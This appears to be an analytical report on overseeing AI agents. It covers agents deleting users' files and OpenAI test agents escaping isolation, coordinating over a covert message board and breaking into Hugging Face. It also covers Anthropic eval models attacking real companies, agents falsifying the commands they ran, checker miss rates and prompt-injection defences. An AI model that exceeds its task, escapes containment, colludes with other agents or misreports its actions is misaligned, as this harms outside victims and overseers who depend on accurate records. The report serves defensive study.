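The agent's instructions already prohibited destructive actions unless the user asked for them. When Crane demanded an explanation, the agent quoted this rule and admitted breaking it. Crane calls the reply a confession, but a language model wrote it afterwards in answer to a question, so it may not describe what led to the deletion. The rule was only text in the agent's instructions, and nothing enforced it. "Every tool we've built is for a human in the loop," Crane told ABC News.

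### Other deletions

In September 2026, a developer wrote on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. The post has since disappeared, and TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* treats the story as an allegation.

InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), from a Ukrainian news site, gives the most detailed account of the incident. The developer had given the agent eleven repair jobs on software that analyses stock options and told it to work only on copies. The first ten went well. In the eleventh, the agent had to clear out a test copy that contained 614 links to the developer's working files. It treated the links as ordinary folders, followed them and deleted what it found. It then told the developer to stop and read its message, which included the words *'I broke something'*, later used as the title of Fadilpašić (2026).

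If this deletion ran at a steady pace, the overseer in the earlier reaction-time example, who needed 100 seconds, would have saved about 1,400 of the 48,218 files. She might have been slower, because the agent was supposed to delete about 7,300 other files, so seeing files disappear would not have worried her at first. Ten successful jobs in a row may also have made her less alert.

The agent only had to read the originals, so running it under an account without permission to change them would have prevented the damage. A remote backup would have made the damage reversible, but SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* reports that there was none and that the deletion also ruined the project's file history. As at PocketOS, the data needed to undo the mistake was stored where the agent could damage it.

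On 19 July, a person interrupted a deletion, but too late to prevent serious loss. According to *Anatomy of a Catastrophe*, a blog post by The CyberSec Guru, the director of a project that documents ancient inscriptions for the Mythic Society in Bengaluru had asked Claude Code to clear a cache. A faulty command began deleting everything it could reach. The agent recognised the problem and twice tried to stop the command, but an automated check blocked both attempts. The director shut the environment down by hand after four minutes.

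The society lost about 15% of its records, including the only photographs of some heritage sites. Recovery software could still list the file names, but the disk had already erased the contents. This account is second-hand and omits how much more the command would have deleted. If it is accurate, the check failed in a way that designers should test for, because software that is allowed to start a command should also be able to stop it.

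Tom's Hardware has reported at least two more cases of agents deleting users' files. *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* describes a loss that happened during a test of safeguards against such losses. *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* describes an agent that deleted the directory while trying to undo its own mistake.

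In most of these cases, the agent was tidying up or repairing something, and deleting files is a normal part of such work. Requiring approval for every deletion would therefore produce many routine prompts, and people would probably approve the rare disastrous deletion along with the rest. Limiting where an agent can delete things avoids this problem.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face: seven weeks of warnings

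In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. The test, called ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. Each agent was supposed to work in isolation, without internet access. But the agents could download software from an internal package store, and they began using it to leave messages for one another.

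The following timeline comes from OpenAI's technical report on the incident, except for the date on which Hugging Face cut off the agents.

| Date | What the agents did | What people saw and decided |
|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Agents in training left each other notes and reached the internet | Around 26 May, an internal team observed both |
| 26–27 June | Agents in a security test gained administrator access to the package store | Responders traced an alert to the test, and on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
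| 4–5 July | Heavy activity made the store unavailable | Responders found the administrator access, took the store offline and revoked the agents' credentials |
| 6–7 July | | Staff brought a rebuilt store online and resumed security tests |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again and set up a new message board | OpenAI did not detect this |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromised parts of Hugging Face | Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July |
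| 16–17 July | | Hugging Face disclosed the attack, and OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data were affected |
| 19 July | Agents took over parts of OpenAI's research systems | An alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the runs at 17:37 |
| 20 July | | OpenAI connected its agents with the attack and blocked the test |

On 27 June, the responders knew which test had caused the alert and that its agents were using the package store to exchange messages. OpenAI doesn't explain why the on-call staff saw no need to stop the test. A hacking test is supposed to produce activity that looks like an attack, so they may have taken the alert as a sign that the test was working.

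One team had seen the messages in May and another had seen them on 27 June, but OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board, or what it meant, when they dealt with the outage in early July. Staff closed the routes the agents had used and resumed testing two days after finding the break-in. Agents were back on the internet just after midnight on 8 July.

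The attack was slow compared with the deletions. According to a Hugging Face analysis cited by The Decoder, it involved roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, or about one every 12 seconds. OpenAI's staff could have prevented it without quick reactions, because they had two weeks after the June alert to pause these tests until they understood the agents' behaviour.

On 19 July, five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first attempts to stop the runs. Agents read 956 stored passwords, keys and other secrets at 14:43 and gained control of an underlying machine at 15:59. One agent completed its assigned task at 17:34, three minutes before the responders began to shut the test down.

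OpenAI's new monitoring is meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff can't confirm within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. On 19 July, that would have meant a pause by 13:03, more than an hour and a half before agents read the secrets, provided staff paused the right runs.

OpenAI took another ten days to find everything that needed to be stopped. By 23 July, it reported that it had shut down all work involving the family of research models behind most of the attack. On 29 July, it found one more version still running.

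### The outside assessment

The main independent account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They examined more than 70,000 messages and files, and the records of about 1,300 agents.

They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the main message board and that 700 had joined the attack. Many had impossible tasks. The agents wanted to trick the test's scoring program, and they apparently broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how it worked, though OpenAI puts more emphasis on the search for answers to the tasks. Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task but joined anyway, partly to help the others.

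Because so many agents were involved, even a modest sample might have exposed the behaviour. More than 50 agents joined the board within a few hours of the first message on 8 July. A prompt 5% sample, like the one in the earlier example, would have had a 72% chance of catching at least one of those 50, and would almost certainly have caught at least one of all 1,200. The attack on Hugging Face began more than two days after the first message, so there was time to act.

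The records were extremely long, however, so reading them would not have been easy. METR's team had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents it describes as "often-unreliable", and it used about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI.

In about 7% of the records, agents had also made it look as though they had run a different command from the one they ran. All the examples METR found were small tests. Greenblatt (2026) writes in a summary that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. But after-the-fact review depends on accurate records, and METR couldn't rule out that it had missed more sophisticated falsification.

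OpenAI and the investigators agreed that the assessment would not cover the company's safeguards or its response. OpenAI is therefore the only source for what staff saw and decided. The company had reasons to play down its mistakes, although its account includes the advice of 27 June and the delay on 19 July, which reflect badly on it.

### Anthropic: three incidents found in the records

OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July. Two days later, Anthropic began searching the records of its own security tests for signs that its models had reached the internet. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the review covered 141,006 runs and found six in which a model had gained access to real organisations' systems. The earliest dated from April.

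The models' instructions said they were in a simulation with no internet access. In fact the machines were connected, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the test environment. The six runs made up three incidents:

- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose website shared a name with the fictional target. It obtained credentials and access to several hundred rows of live data. In every run it eventually recognised that the system was real, but it didn't stop for that reason.
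- Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package on PyPI, a public registry for Python software. In about an hour, 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to go further into its systems. PyPI's own security systems then removed the package.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. Later in the run, it concluded that the target was real and stopped.

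The registry's automation removed the package when nobody at Anthropic knew it existed. The automation didn't need to identify the package's author or the purpose of the test. But it could act only on the package, so it did nothing about the credentials the model had already taken.

Anthropic notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July. It reached two of the three, and neither had noticed anything. Hugging Face, by contrast, had detected the attack on its systems and cut the agents off before OpenAI knew about it. A deployer can't count on victims to report what its agents do, especially smaller organisations that may not watch their systems as closely.

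A random sample would probably have missed the six harmful runs. Only about one run in 23,500 was harmful, and the same 5% sample would have had a 14% chance of catching any of them. Anthropic had to search the whole collection, which would take one person 2,350 hours at a minute per run. Its staff found all three incidents by the second day, so they presumably used software to narrow the search.

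Anthropic could probably have found the April incident months earlier by running such a search. The company acknowledges that live monitoring of the tests, a more thorough review of the records, or a proper check of the internet connections could have helped.

Anthropic is also somewhat encouraged that its newest model was the one that stopped by itself. This is weak evidence of progress, as Anthropic accepts, because there was only one incident for each model and the tasks differed. The model had also broken into a company's system before it stopped.

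### Failing to see and failing to act

Anthropic's staff stopped all their security tests on the day they found the first suspicious records. They had failed to look earlier, and better monitoring would have helped. OpenAI's staff had an alert and investigated it, but on 27 June they made the wrong decision and let the run continue.

OpenAI also failed to notice that its agents were back on the internet for eleven days before the alert of 19 July. The company says that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may be true, but an earlier alert would have helped only if the team had then stopped the agents, and the June alert had not led anyone to stop them.

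Knight Capital had a third kind of failure, in which 97 warning emails arrived but nobody read them. To identify its problem, a deployer could record when each warning appeared, when a person first read it, and when someone decided what to do. The deployer needs better alerts if people take a long time to read warnings, and clearer rules about stopping if they take a long time to decide or if a decision to continue turns out to be wrong.

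Whether to stop depends on costs as well as on how likely the alert is to be genuine. Ignoring smaller effects, pausing is worthwhile if

*chance that the alert is genuine > cost of a pause / harm the pause would prevent*

Suppose pausing a test wastes $50,000 of computing time, and an escape would do $10 million of harm. Staff should then pause if more than one alert in 200 is genuine. This policy would be right even if most pauses were unnecessary. On-call staff may find this hard to accept, because they immediately see the cost of a needless pause but never see the attack that a good one prevents.

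OpenAI's new rule takes some of this burden off staff by requiring the activity to pause unless they can show that the alert is false. In June, the run continued because nobody saw enough reason to stop it. The company is also working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers an urgent alert.

The rule could still fail if staff get so many false alerts that they start dismissing them quickly, as people do with approval prompts. It also covers only pausing the agents. OpenAI's staff stopped the agents on 5 July, but restarting them two days later undid much of the benefit. The company therefore also plans to specify who can approve a restart. That person would need to check whether anyone has dealt with the behaviour, as well as whether the last route is closed.

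### How the cases compare

| Case | How long the harm took | First warning to a person | What ended it | What could have changed the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS, April | 9 seconds | After the deletion | The command finished, and Railway later restored the data | A narrower token or a 48-hour delay |
| Mythic Society, July | 4 minutes | During the deletion | The project's director shut the environment down | Limits on what the agent could delete, and separate backups |
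| 48,000 files, September (alleged) | 103 seconds | After the deletion | The command finished | Read-only access to the originals, or a remote backup |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face, July | About two and a half days | More than six weeks before the attack | Hugging Face cut off access, and OpenAI stopped the tests six days later | A longer pause after the alert of 27 June or the outage |
| Anthropic's tests, from April | About an hour for the package | None until the review in July | The registry removed the package, and one model stopped by itself | A check of the internet connections, or live monitoring |

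No one stepped in before serious harm occurred in any of these cases. OpenAI's intervention on 5 July came closest, but it kept the agents off the internet for less than three days. Hugging Face and the Mythic Society's director each limited an attack or a deletion that was already under way.

People sometimes stop agents in time, but refusing a dangerous command leaves little to report. In Anthropic's trial, 143 testers refused a dangerous command, and none of those refusals would have made the news in ordinary work. Deployers could learn more by recording near misses, including who noticed the problem and how long they had to act.

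### Why safety tests differ from ordinary use

The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic happened in tests of the models' maximum capabilities. The companies therefore switched off filters that normally block attacks and instructed the models to break into a system. A customer who asks an agent to file expenses does neither, so the number of agents that attacked Hugging Face is weak evidence of the risk in an ordinary office.

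OpenAI later repeated the test with the instructions and surrounding software from its commercial coding product. In preliminary experiments, the models' tendency to compromise systems outside their task fell to less than 1% of its previous level. OpenAI also found that its automated check would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs it examined. Anthropic says that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what its models did. Both companies reached these conclusions after the incidents, when they knew what to look for.

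Even a hundredfold reduction might not be enough when agents can share what they find. If 7 agents had attacked Hugging Face instead of 700, the attack would have been much smaller, but a single agent found working credentials and posted them for the others.

The tests also gave agents impossible tasks unusually often. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so each was about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other task. OpenAI also gave some agents far more time to reason than its customers can buy, and these agents were more likely to join the board the longer they worked.

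Agents in ordinary use also run into obstacles. The PocketOS agent had its usual safeguards, and nobody had asked it to attack anything. When a credential didn't work, it looked for a workaround. In one respect its situation was more dangerous than that of the agents in the tests, because it was working close to a customer's live data and a token that could delete that data.

The missing filters don't explain the decisions OpenAI's staff made either. Any company that runs agents may have to decide whether an alert that is odd but can be explained justifies stopping useful work, and when it is safe to resume it.

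## Engineering measures and how well they have worked

In several of the agent incidents, the damage depended more on what someone had set up beforehand than on how anyone reacted. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the point where a failure becomes visible from the point where its cause entered the system. At PocketOS, for example, the cause was the overly broad token.

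A deployer can limit an agent's permissions, isolate it, approve its plan, check each action, delay its effects and stop the run. These measures apply in roughly that order, so each has to handle what the earlier ones let through.

### Permissions set in advance

A permission is a rule that other software enforces. If an agent tries to delete the live database without permission, the database rejects the attempt, and nobody has to notice it. But someone has to anticipate the danger and write a rule that prevents it without blocking what the agent needs for its work.

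Companies seem to write firm rules for a few actions and leave the rest to other measures. In *Running auto mode in production*, a set of customer stories published by Anthropic, Vorwerck (2026) reports that engineers at the self-driving company Nuro deny the most dangerous commands outright. A manager at the healthcare company Garner Health doesn't let agents send emails or chat messages on their own.

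Many rules that look like permissions are only requests. Developers often write them in CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions for Claude Code, and the agent can fail to follow them, as the PocketOS agent did with its own instructions. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) compared the security rules in such files with Claude Code's built-in controls. A classifier estimated that a control could enforce 16.6% of the rules, but human labels confirmed only about a third of those matches, so the true share would be nearer 6%. A permission can match a command, a file path or a web address, so it can't enforce a rule like "never commit secrets", which depends on what a file contains.

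### Isolation

An isolated agent works in a sandbox, usually on its own copy of the files and with little or no network access. This limits the damage without anyone having to predict how the agent will go wrong. Isolation suits programming well because a developer can inspect the code before it leaves the sandbox.

Sandboxing suits an expenses agent badly, since an expense claim is useless if it never leaves the sandbox. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxes as safe but laborious. Someone has to configure each new capability, and anything that needs the network breaks the isolation. Deployers therefore make exceptions, and OpenAI's test agents escaped through one such exception, the internal package store.

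A sandbox can also work as intended and still allow harm. *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (Bhushan, 2026) describes a security exercise that the UK AI Security Institute ran 122 times. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. The environment let them do more than the testers had meant to authorise, so they didn't have to escape it.

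### Approving the plan

With plan approval, the agent lists its intended steps and a person corrects them before it acts. One decision can replace dozens of approval requests, and users seem to read plans more carefully than individual requests. Reviewing a plan is a good way to catch a misunderstood goal. However, the person approves the plan before the agent has learned much about the task, and the agent can depart from it unless another measure prevents that.

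*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) builds security rules into an agent's planning to prevent prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in an email or web page that the agent will read. The system labels all data as trusted or untrusted, and anything derived from both counts as untrusted. Once an agent has read untrusted text, it needs a person's approval for any action with real consequences. The agent can avoid needing approval by passing the text from one tool to another without reading it.

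Earlier agents of this kind planned without information about the rules and repeatedly triggered them. Kolluri and colleagues' agent, Prudentia, uses the rules to look for a way to work that needs fewer approvals. It can also prompt a person to endorse a piece of data. If a harmless email contains ten tasks, one endorsement of the email replaces ten separate approvals.

To compare agents, they defined two measures:

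- **Human-in-the-loop load** is the total number of times a person has to intervene, counted over the tasks the agent completes.
- **TCR@k** is the share of all tasks that the agent completes with at most *k* interventions in each.

Suppose an agent completes four of five tasks, with 0, 0, 1 and 4 interventions, and fails the fifth. Its load is 5. Its TCR@0 is 40%, its TCR@1 is 60% and its TCR@4 is 80%.

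The table gives results for one of OpenAI's smaller models, o3-mini, on a set of office, banking, travel and messaging tasks.

| Agent | Human-in-the-loop load | Tasks completed with no intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential action | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Asks only when the labels require it | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| Also keeps untrusted text sealed | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia, which also plans around the rules | About 17 | 59.1% |

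With another model, o4-mini, Prudentia had a load of 19.2, compared with 36.8 for the next best agent, but completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% against 75.7%). On a second set of tasks, which involved posting comments and voting on websites, it needed no interventions and no attack succeeded. Attackers diverted an unprotected agent in 15% to 61% of cases, depending on the model and site.

No people took part in these tests. Kolluri and colleagues assumed that a person would approve every legitimate action and stop every attack, but the experiments on reviewers give little reason to expect this. An endorsement can also allow more actions than an approval. If someone carelessly endorses an email with hidden instructions, all the actions that follow from it can go ahead. The guarantee covers only injected instructions, so an agent that misunderstands a trusted request can still delete the wrong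 files without triggering a prompt.

### An automated check of each action

Claude Code's automated check, which Anthropic calls auto mode, replaces most approval prompts with a decision by a language model. A proposed action goes through these steps:

1. Reading, searching and editing files inside the project go ahead without a check, as do actions that the user's own narrow rules allow.
2. For anything else, such as a shell command or a web request, the model gives a quick yes or no and blocks if in doubt.
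3. If the quick answer is to block, the model considers the action again, this time reasoning before it decides.
4. A blocked action goes back to the agent with the reason and an instruction to find a safer way.
5. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. If it is running with no user present, it ends the process.

The checking model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations and the output of its tools, so that neither the agent's justifications nor text from a hostile web page can directly influence the model's decision. But the remaining input doesn't always show what a command will affect. If the agent cancels a job by its number, the input may not show whose job it is.

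The second look makes the check tolerable to use but less strict. In Anthropic's tests, the quick answer alone would have blocked 850 of 10,000 harmless actions, and the full process blocked 40. But the share of dangerous actions that got through rose from 6.6% to 17%. For the company in the earlier example, with 5 dangerous actions a day among 10,000, that means about 800 fewer wrong blocks each day, but roughly one more dangerous action getting through every two days. The 17% comes from only 52 real cases, so the true figure could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

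Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced the check on 24 March as a research preview. On 14 August, Anthropic made it the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. On 22 October, it announced that most of its Claude apps would follow a week later on the same plans. By 12 November, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive Claude Code sessions started with the check on every plan.

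Anthropic also uses the check internally and has described some of the actions it blocked. In one case, an agent tried to end processes across about two thousand groups of running programs and had queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs in progress. In another, an employee asked for read-only access to billing data, and the agent chose a role with full administrative control. These examples show what kind of harm the check can prevent, but Anthropic chose them and didn't publish what the check missed in the same period.

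The safety company Apollo Research tested the check against a set of attacks. After Anthropic strengthened the check, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, but that result includes attacks Anthropic had seen. On attacks Anthropic had not seen, the stronger check caught about half of those the earlier version had missed and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. If the earlier version missed 12% of these unseen attacks, the stronger one would miss about 8%. Such attacks are much rarer and more malicious than an agent's ordinary mistakes, so neither figure predicts the miss rate in normal use.

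Another test, which Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, measured prompt injection. None of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models with the check on. But only 0.09% succeeded with all permission checks off, so most of the protection came from the models themselves. The check in OpenAI's Codex made a larger difference, reducing the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol from 19% to 6%.

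Some customers follow Anthropic's advice to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. An engineer at the payroll company Gusto told Vorwerck that when he works on live systems, he turns off auto mode and verifies each tool call by hand.

#### What the check needs to know

The check did far worse in an outside test on requests with unstated limits. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, gave Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code 128 maintenance tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. The products' checks approved 54% to 93% of actions that went beyond the intended scope. They blocked permitted actions about as often as forbidden ones.

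In one job, the user asked the agent to delete old test output for a range of tickets but didn't say whose. The agent proposed deleting a colleague's files, and the check approved the deletion. For 132 of the 143 forbidden actions, the rule against the action appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request stating its scope, and resubmitted the same actions to the check without running them.

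| Product | Forbidden actions approved, before and after | Permitted actions blocked, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% |
| Codex | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% |

Switching to a stronger model didn't reliably help. Giving the check more information about the files and jobs helped only when the request stated the scope. When the agents repeated all the jobs with a sentence stating the scope added to the request, they proposed no forbidden actions in 384 runs.

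This is a strong argument for asking users to state limits, and plan approval is a natural time to ask. Yang and colleagues probably overstate the benefit, because they took the sentences from the answer key, while a real user may forget a limit or get it wrong. A clear limit also doesn't guarantee that a check will enforce it. Codex's check approved some actions it had rated as poorly authorised, because it rated the likely harm as low.

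A check that reads only the command can also miss what the command does. The same command to clear build files may delete a temporary folder in one project and the source code in another, depending on a file it calls. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents Caper, a system that first runs the command in a sandbox, gives a language model a short report of the effects, and then keeps or reverses them.

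In a test on 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool also destroyed a file, harm occurred in 62.7% of tasks with Claude Code's own check and in 6.9% with Caper in its place. Caper blocked only 2% of matching tasks in which the tool was harmless. The difference was smaller on 682 more varied tasks, where harm occurred in 14.8% with Claude Code's check and 10.0% with Caper. Trying out a command in a sandbox adds just 0.5 to 1.5 seconds, but it works only if the sandbox can contain everything the command does.

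### Delay and reversible actions

Reversible design extends Caper's approach to the real system. Actions take effect in a form that people can still undo, which gives them more time to react. For example, Railway waits 48 hours before deleting a volume.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for a true undo. The system must have saved the earlier state in full. The person or program responsible must be able to restore it without anyone else's help. Nobody outside can have seen or acted on the change. A backup that only the hosting company can reach fails the second condition, which is roughly what happened to PocketOS, and a leaked password fails the third.

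Undoing one change can also destroy another. In Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, restoring a saved copy of a file erased whatever a colleague had added since. Merging the versions worked when the colleague had edited a different paragraph, but overlapping edits had to wait for someone to resolve them.

They also classified 536 tools that agents use. Of these, 333 only read information, and 115 of the other 203 were placed in the class for actions that are hardest to recover from. The labels are drafts, and when one of the researchers reviewed 148 of them with AI assistance, he agreed with 75 and judged that in 67 cases the action was harder to undo than the label indicated. A deployer who relies on labels will therefore sometimes treat an irreversible action as reversible.

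Labelling actions does not by itself reduce the number of prompts. In a replay of 1,209 harmless runs, a gate based on the labels would have produced 1,904 prompts, compared with 1,895 for a rule that required one before every change. To save people's attention, a deployer has to make the actions themselves easier to undo.

One way to protect files is to hold an agent's changes in a separate layer until the user accepts them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes such a system, in which the agent can't accept its own changes. When Wu and colleagues tested it, 35.3% of the tasks with a destructive tool still ended in harm. But in that test the agent had to decide what to undo after seeing a summary of its changes, so the result doesn't measure how well the user's final review would work.

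An agent's actions are much harder to undo outside its own workspace. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores files but can't reverse network requests or calls to other services. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found a way to roll back changes in only 27 of 435 works on agents with lasting memory, and ways to undo outside effects such as payments were rarer still.

### Stopping and revoking

Stop controls deal with actions that got past the other safeguards. The easiest to build is a limit on how many deletions an agent can make or how much money it can use. Like the automatic pauses in financial markets, such a limit works without anyone having to understand the fault. Claude Code has a similar limit of three blocked actions in a row, which stops an agent that keeps trying but not one whose first harmful action gets through.

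In *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), the US agencies for technical standards (NIST), signals intelligence (NSA) and infrastructure security (CISA) list ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test highly capable agents. These include shutting down unwanted activity and verifying containment before restarting the agents. OpenAI got the verification step wrong in July.

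A deployer can prepare for revocation by keeping tokens short-lived and knowing which systems accept them. Giving each agent its own account also helps. If an agent uses an employee's login, disabling that login locks out the employee too, and the records can't show which of them did what.

### Identity and logs across organisations

Separate accounts become more important when agents from different companies work together. Suppose a retailer's agent orders goods from a supplier's agent, which books a delivery through a courier's agent, and the goods go to the wrong address. The retailer has a record of the order, the supplier has one of the booking, and the courier has one of the delivery. No overseer sees all three records, and each may look correct.

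To trace the mistake, the companies need to match their records. Each request could identify the agent that sent it and the person or company the agent acts for, and include a task number that stays the same across companies. Each receiving system should also write its own record, because agents can misreport what they did, as some did in the OpenAI incident.

Even then, if each of the three companies keeps a usable record of 90% of its steps, and the gaps are unrelated, only 73% of three-step chains can be traced from end to end. The courier also isn't obliged to open its logs just because it shares a task number, and those logs may contain other customers' data.

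No finished standard covers identity and authorisation for AI agents. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) describes a possible NIST project on identifying agents, linking their actions to the people who authorised them, and keeping logs that nobody can secretly alter. It suggests building on existing standards, including OAuth, which lets one program act for a user on another service, and SCIM, which can create and withdraw accounts on many systems. The project would begin with agents inside a single enterprise and exclude external agents from untrusted sources.

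The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. The project page of the NCCoE, the NIST centre responsible, still lists the paper as open for comment (*Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*). A NIST blog post based on the responses notes that many of the problems have troubled identity systems for decades. This is encouraging for a single company, which can use known solutions, but less so for a chain of companies that must all adopt the same ones.

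### A design for cleaning up cloud storage

A single company can already combine these measures. Suppose an agent cleans up a team's cloud storage once a month and takes 2,000 actions, of which 600 change something.

| Action | Number | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| List files and read their size, age and owner | 1,400 | Runs freely |
| Move old test files to cheaper storage | 350 | Runs freely, because the agent can move them back |
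| Delete old test files | 240 | The files disappear from view, but the storage service keeps them for 30 days |
| Delete files with no recorded owner | 6 | A person approves each one |
| Delete files that customers reach through a public link | 4 | A person approves each one |
| Delete backups, shorten the 30 days or change access rights | 0 | The agent's account can't do this |

Before the run, an employee approves a plan that limits it to this team's files in the test area that have been unused for six months. This reduces the number of prompts from 600 to 11. An automated check also examines the changes and will wrongly block some of them. It would block between 2 and 18 of the 590 changes that don't go to a person, at the rates above of 0.4% in Anthropic's own data and 3% in the outside test. These can wait in a list for the employee to review at the end of the run. The employee would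 then make at most about 30 decisions in total, which would take an hour at two minutes each. Approving all 600 changes at 20 seconds each would take more than three hours.

A person needs to review the deletion of publicly linked files, even though the storage service could restore them, because customers might follow a broken link before the file is restored. The storage service also pauses the agent after 300 deletions, somewhat above the expected 240. If the agent misreads the dates and tries to delete 50,000 files, the employee will have only 300 to restore. The employee should restore them one by one, because resetting the whole storage area would erase colleagues' recent work.

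The 30-day delay is the weakest part. If the finance team opens a file only at the end of each quarter, nobody will notice it's missing until it has been permanently deleted. The delay has to be longer than the time between uses, so 100 days would be safer. At $20 per terabyte per month, keeping 10 terabytes of deleted files for 100 days costs about $670.

### Who oversees the check?

In this design, software decides on 590 of the 600 changes. Someone still has to find out whether the check works, so the deployer may seem to have only moved the oversight problem from the agent to the check.

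Moving oversight from a person to an automated check makes it easier, because a deployer can test the check in ways that would exhaust a person. Yang and colleagues repeatedly submitted recorded actions to the same checks without running the actions. A deployer could keep a set of 1,000 dangerous actions and repeat the test whenever the model or the rules change. If the check missed about 10% of them, the measured miss rate would be accurate to within roughly two percentage points. People reviewing these tests can take their time, since no agent is waiting for an answer.

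Repeating the test matters because a change that looks like an improvement when only misses are counted can also cause more wrong blocks. When Yang and colleagues gave Claude Code's check a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, it missed 1 of 24 forbidden actions instead of 10. But the new model refused every request that reached the second look, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 permitted actions, wrong blocks rose from 23 to 134.

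Testing can't find dangers that nobody thought to test for. All of a product's users also rely on the same automated check, so one blind spot can affect all of them, whereas inattentive human reviewers miss different things. NIST, NSA and CISA list validating and securing the monitors as a separate practice. Securing them includes keeping the agent away from the check's settings, and Claude Code's check has a default rule against agents changing their own permissions.

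Some of the other measures involve no judgement, so the problem doesn't repeat endlessly. If the check wrongly approves deleting a test file, the storage service still keeps the file, and the limit of 300 still applies. The objection is right where a deployer relies on the check alone, because nothing then limits the harm from its mistakes.

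## Legal duties, staffing and outside reviews

A deployer can limit an agent, delay its actions and test the software that checks it, but the organisation needs to assign someone this work and give them the time and authority to do it. The European Union's AI Act will make human oversight a legal duty for some systems.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the Act applies to "high-risk" systems. Their providers, the companies that develop them or put them on the market, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to:

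1. understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
2. remain aware of automation bias
3. interpret its output correctly
4. decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
5. intervene, or stop it with a button or similar procedure so that it halts in a safe state.

Providers have to make this possible "as appropriate and proportionate", which leaves room to argue about how much is enough.

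A system counts as high-risk if its intended use falls in one of eight listed areas, such as education, employment, law enforcement or the administration of justice. It also counts as high-risk if it is a product that certain EU safety laws already regulate, or a safety component of one. In June 2026, the Council of the EU gave final approval to a delay in the rules for both groups. *Regulating AI Agents* attributes the delay partly to late technical standards. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for the regulated products, so as of December 2026 Article 14 is not yet binding on anyone.

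Many agents will remain outside it even then. An agent that files expenses or a coding agent like the one at PocketOS would probably not count as high-risk. *Regulating AI Agents* cites a study in which experts could not conclusively classify nearly 40% of 106 uses of AI. Agents make classification harder because one agent can do many jobs. For example, a legal agent that analyses leases may do something close to evaluating evidence for a court once there is a lawsuit.

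### The five duties at machine speed

Suppose an employer uses an agent to sort 10,000 job applications, which is a high-risk use. The agent handles two a second, normally rejects 70%, and emails each rejected applicant immediately. It finishes in 83 minutes, while a recruiter who spent two minutes on each application would need 333 hours.

The recruiter can meet part of the first duty in advance by learning which applicants the agent tends to misjudge. During the run she can watch the totals, but she can't read the decisions. A graph would show within a minute if the agent suddenly rejected 95% of applicants, but not if it turned down one good applicant because of a gap in her career.

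The second duty doesn't depend on speed, but people can be aware of automation bias without overcoming it. According to the 2010 review discussed earlier, training and instructions don't prevent it.

The agent could give a reason for each rejection to help with interpretation, but a clear reason can also make a bad decision more convincing. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, describes an example in its *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025). In an experiment, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants less accurately when a computer gave them a wrong recommendation with a simple, limited explanation.

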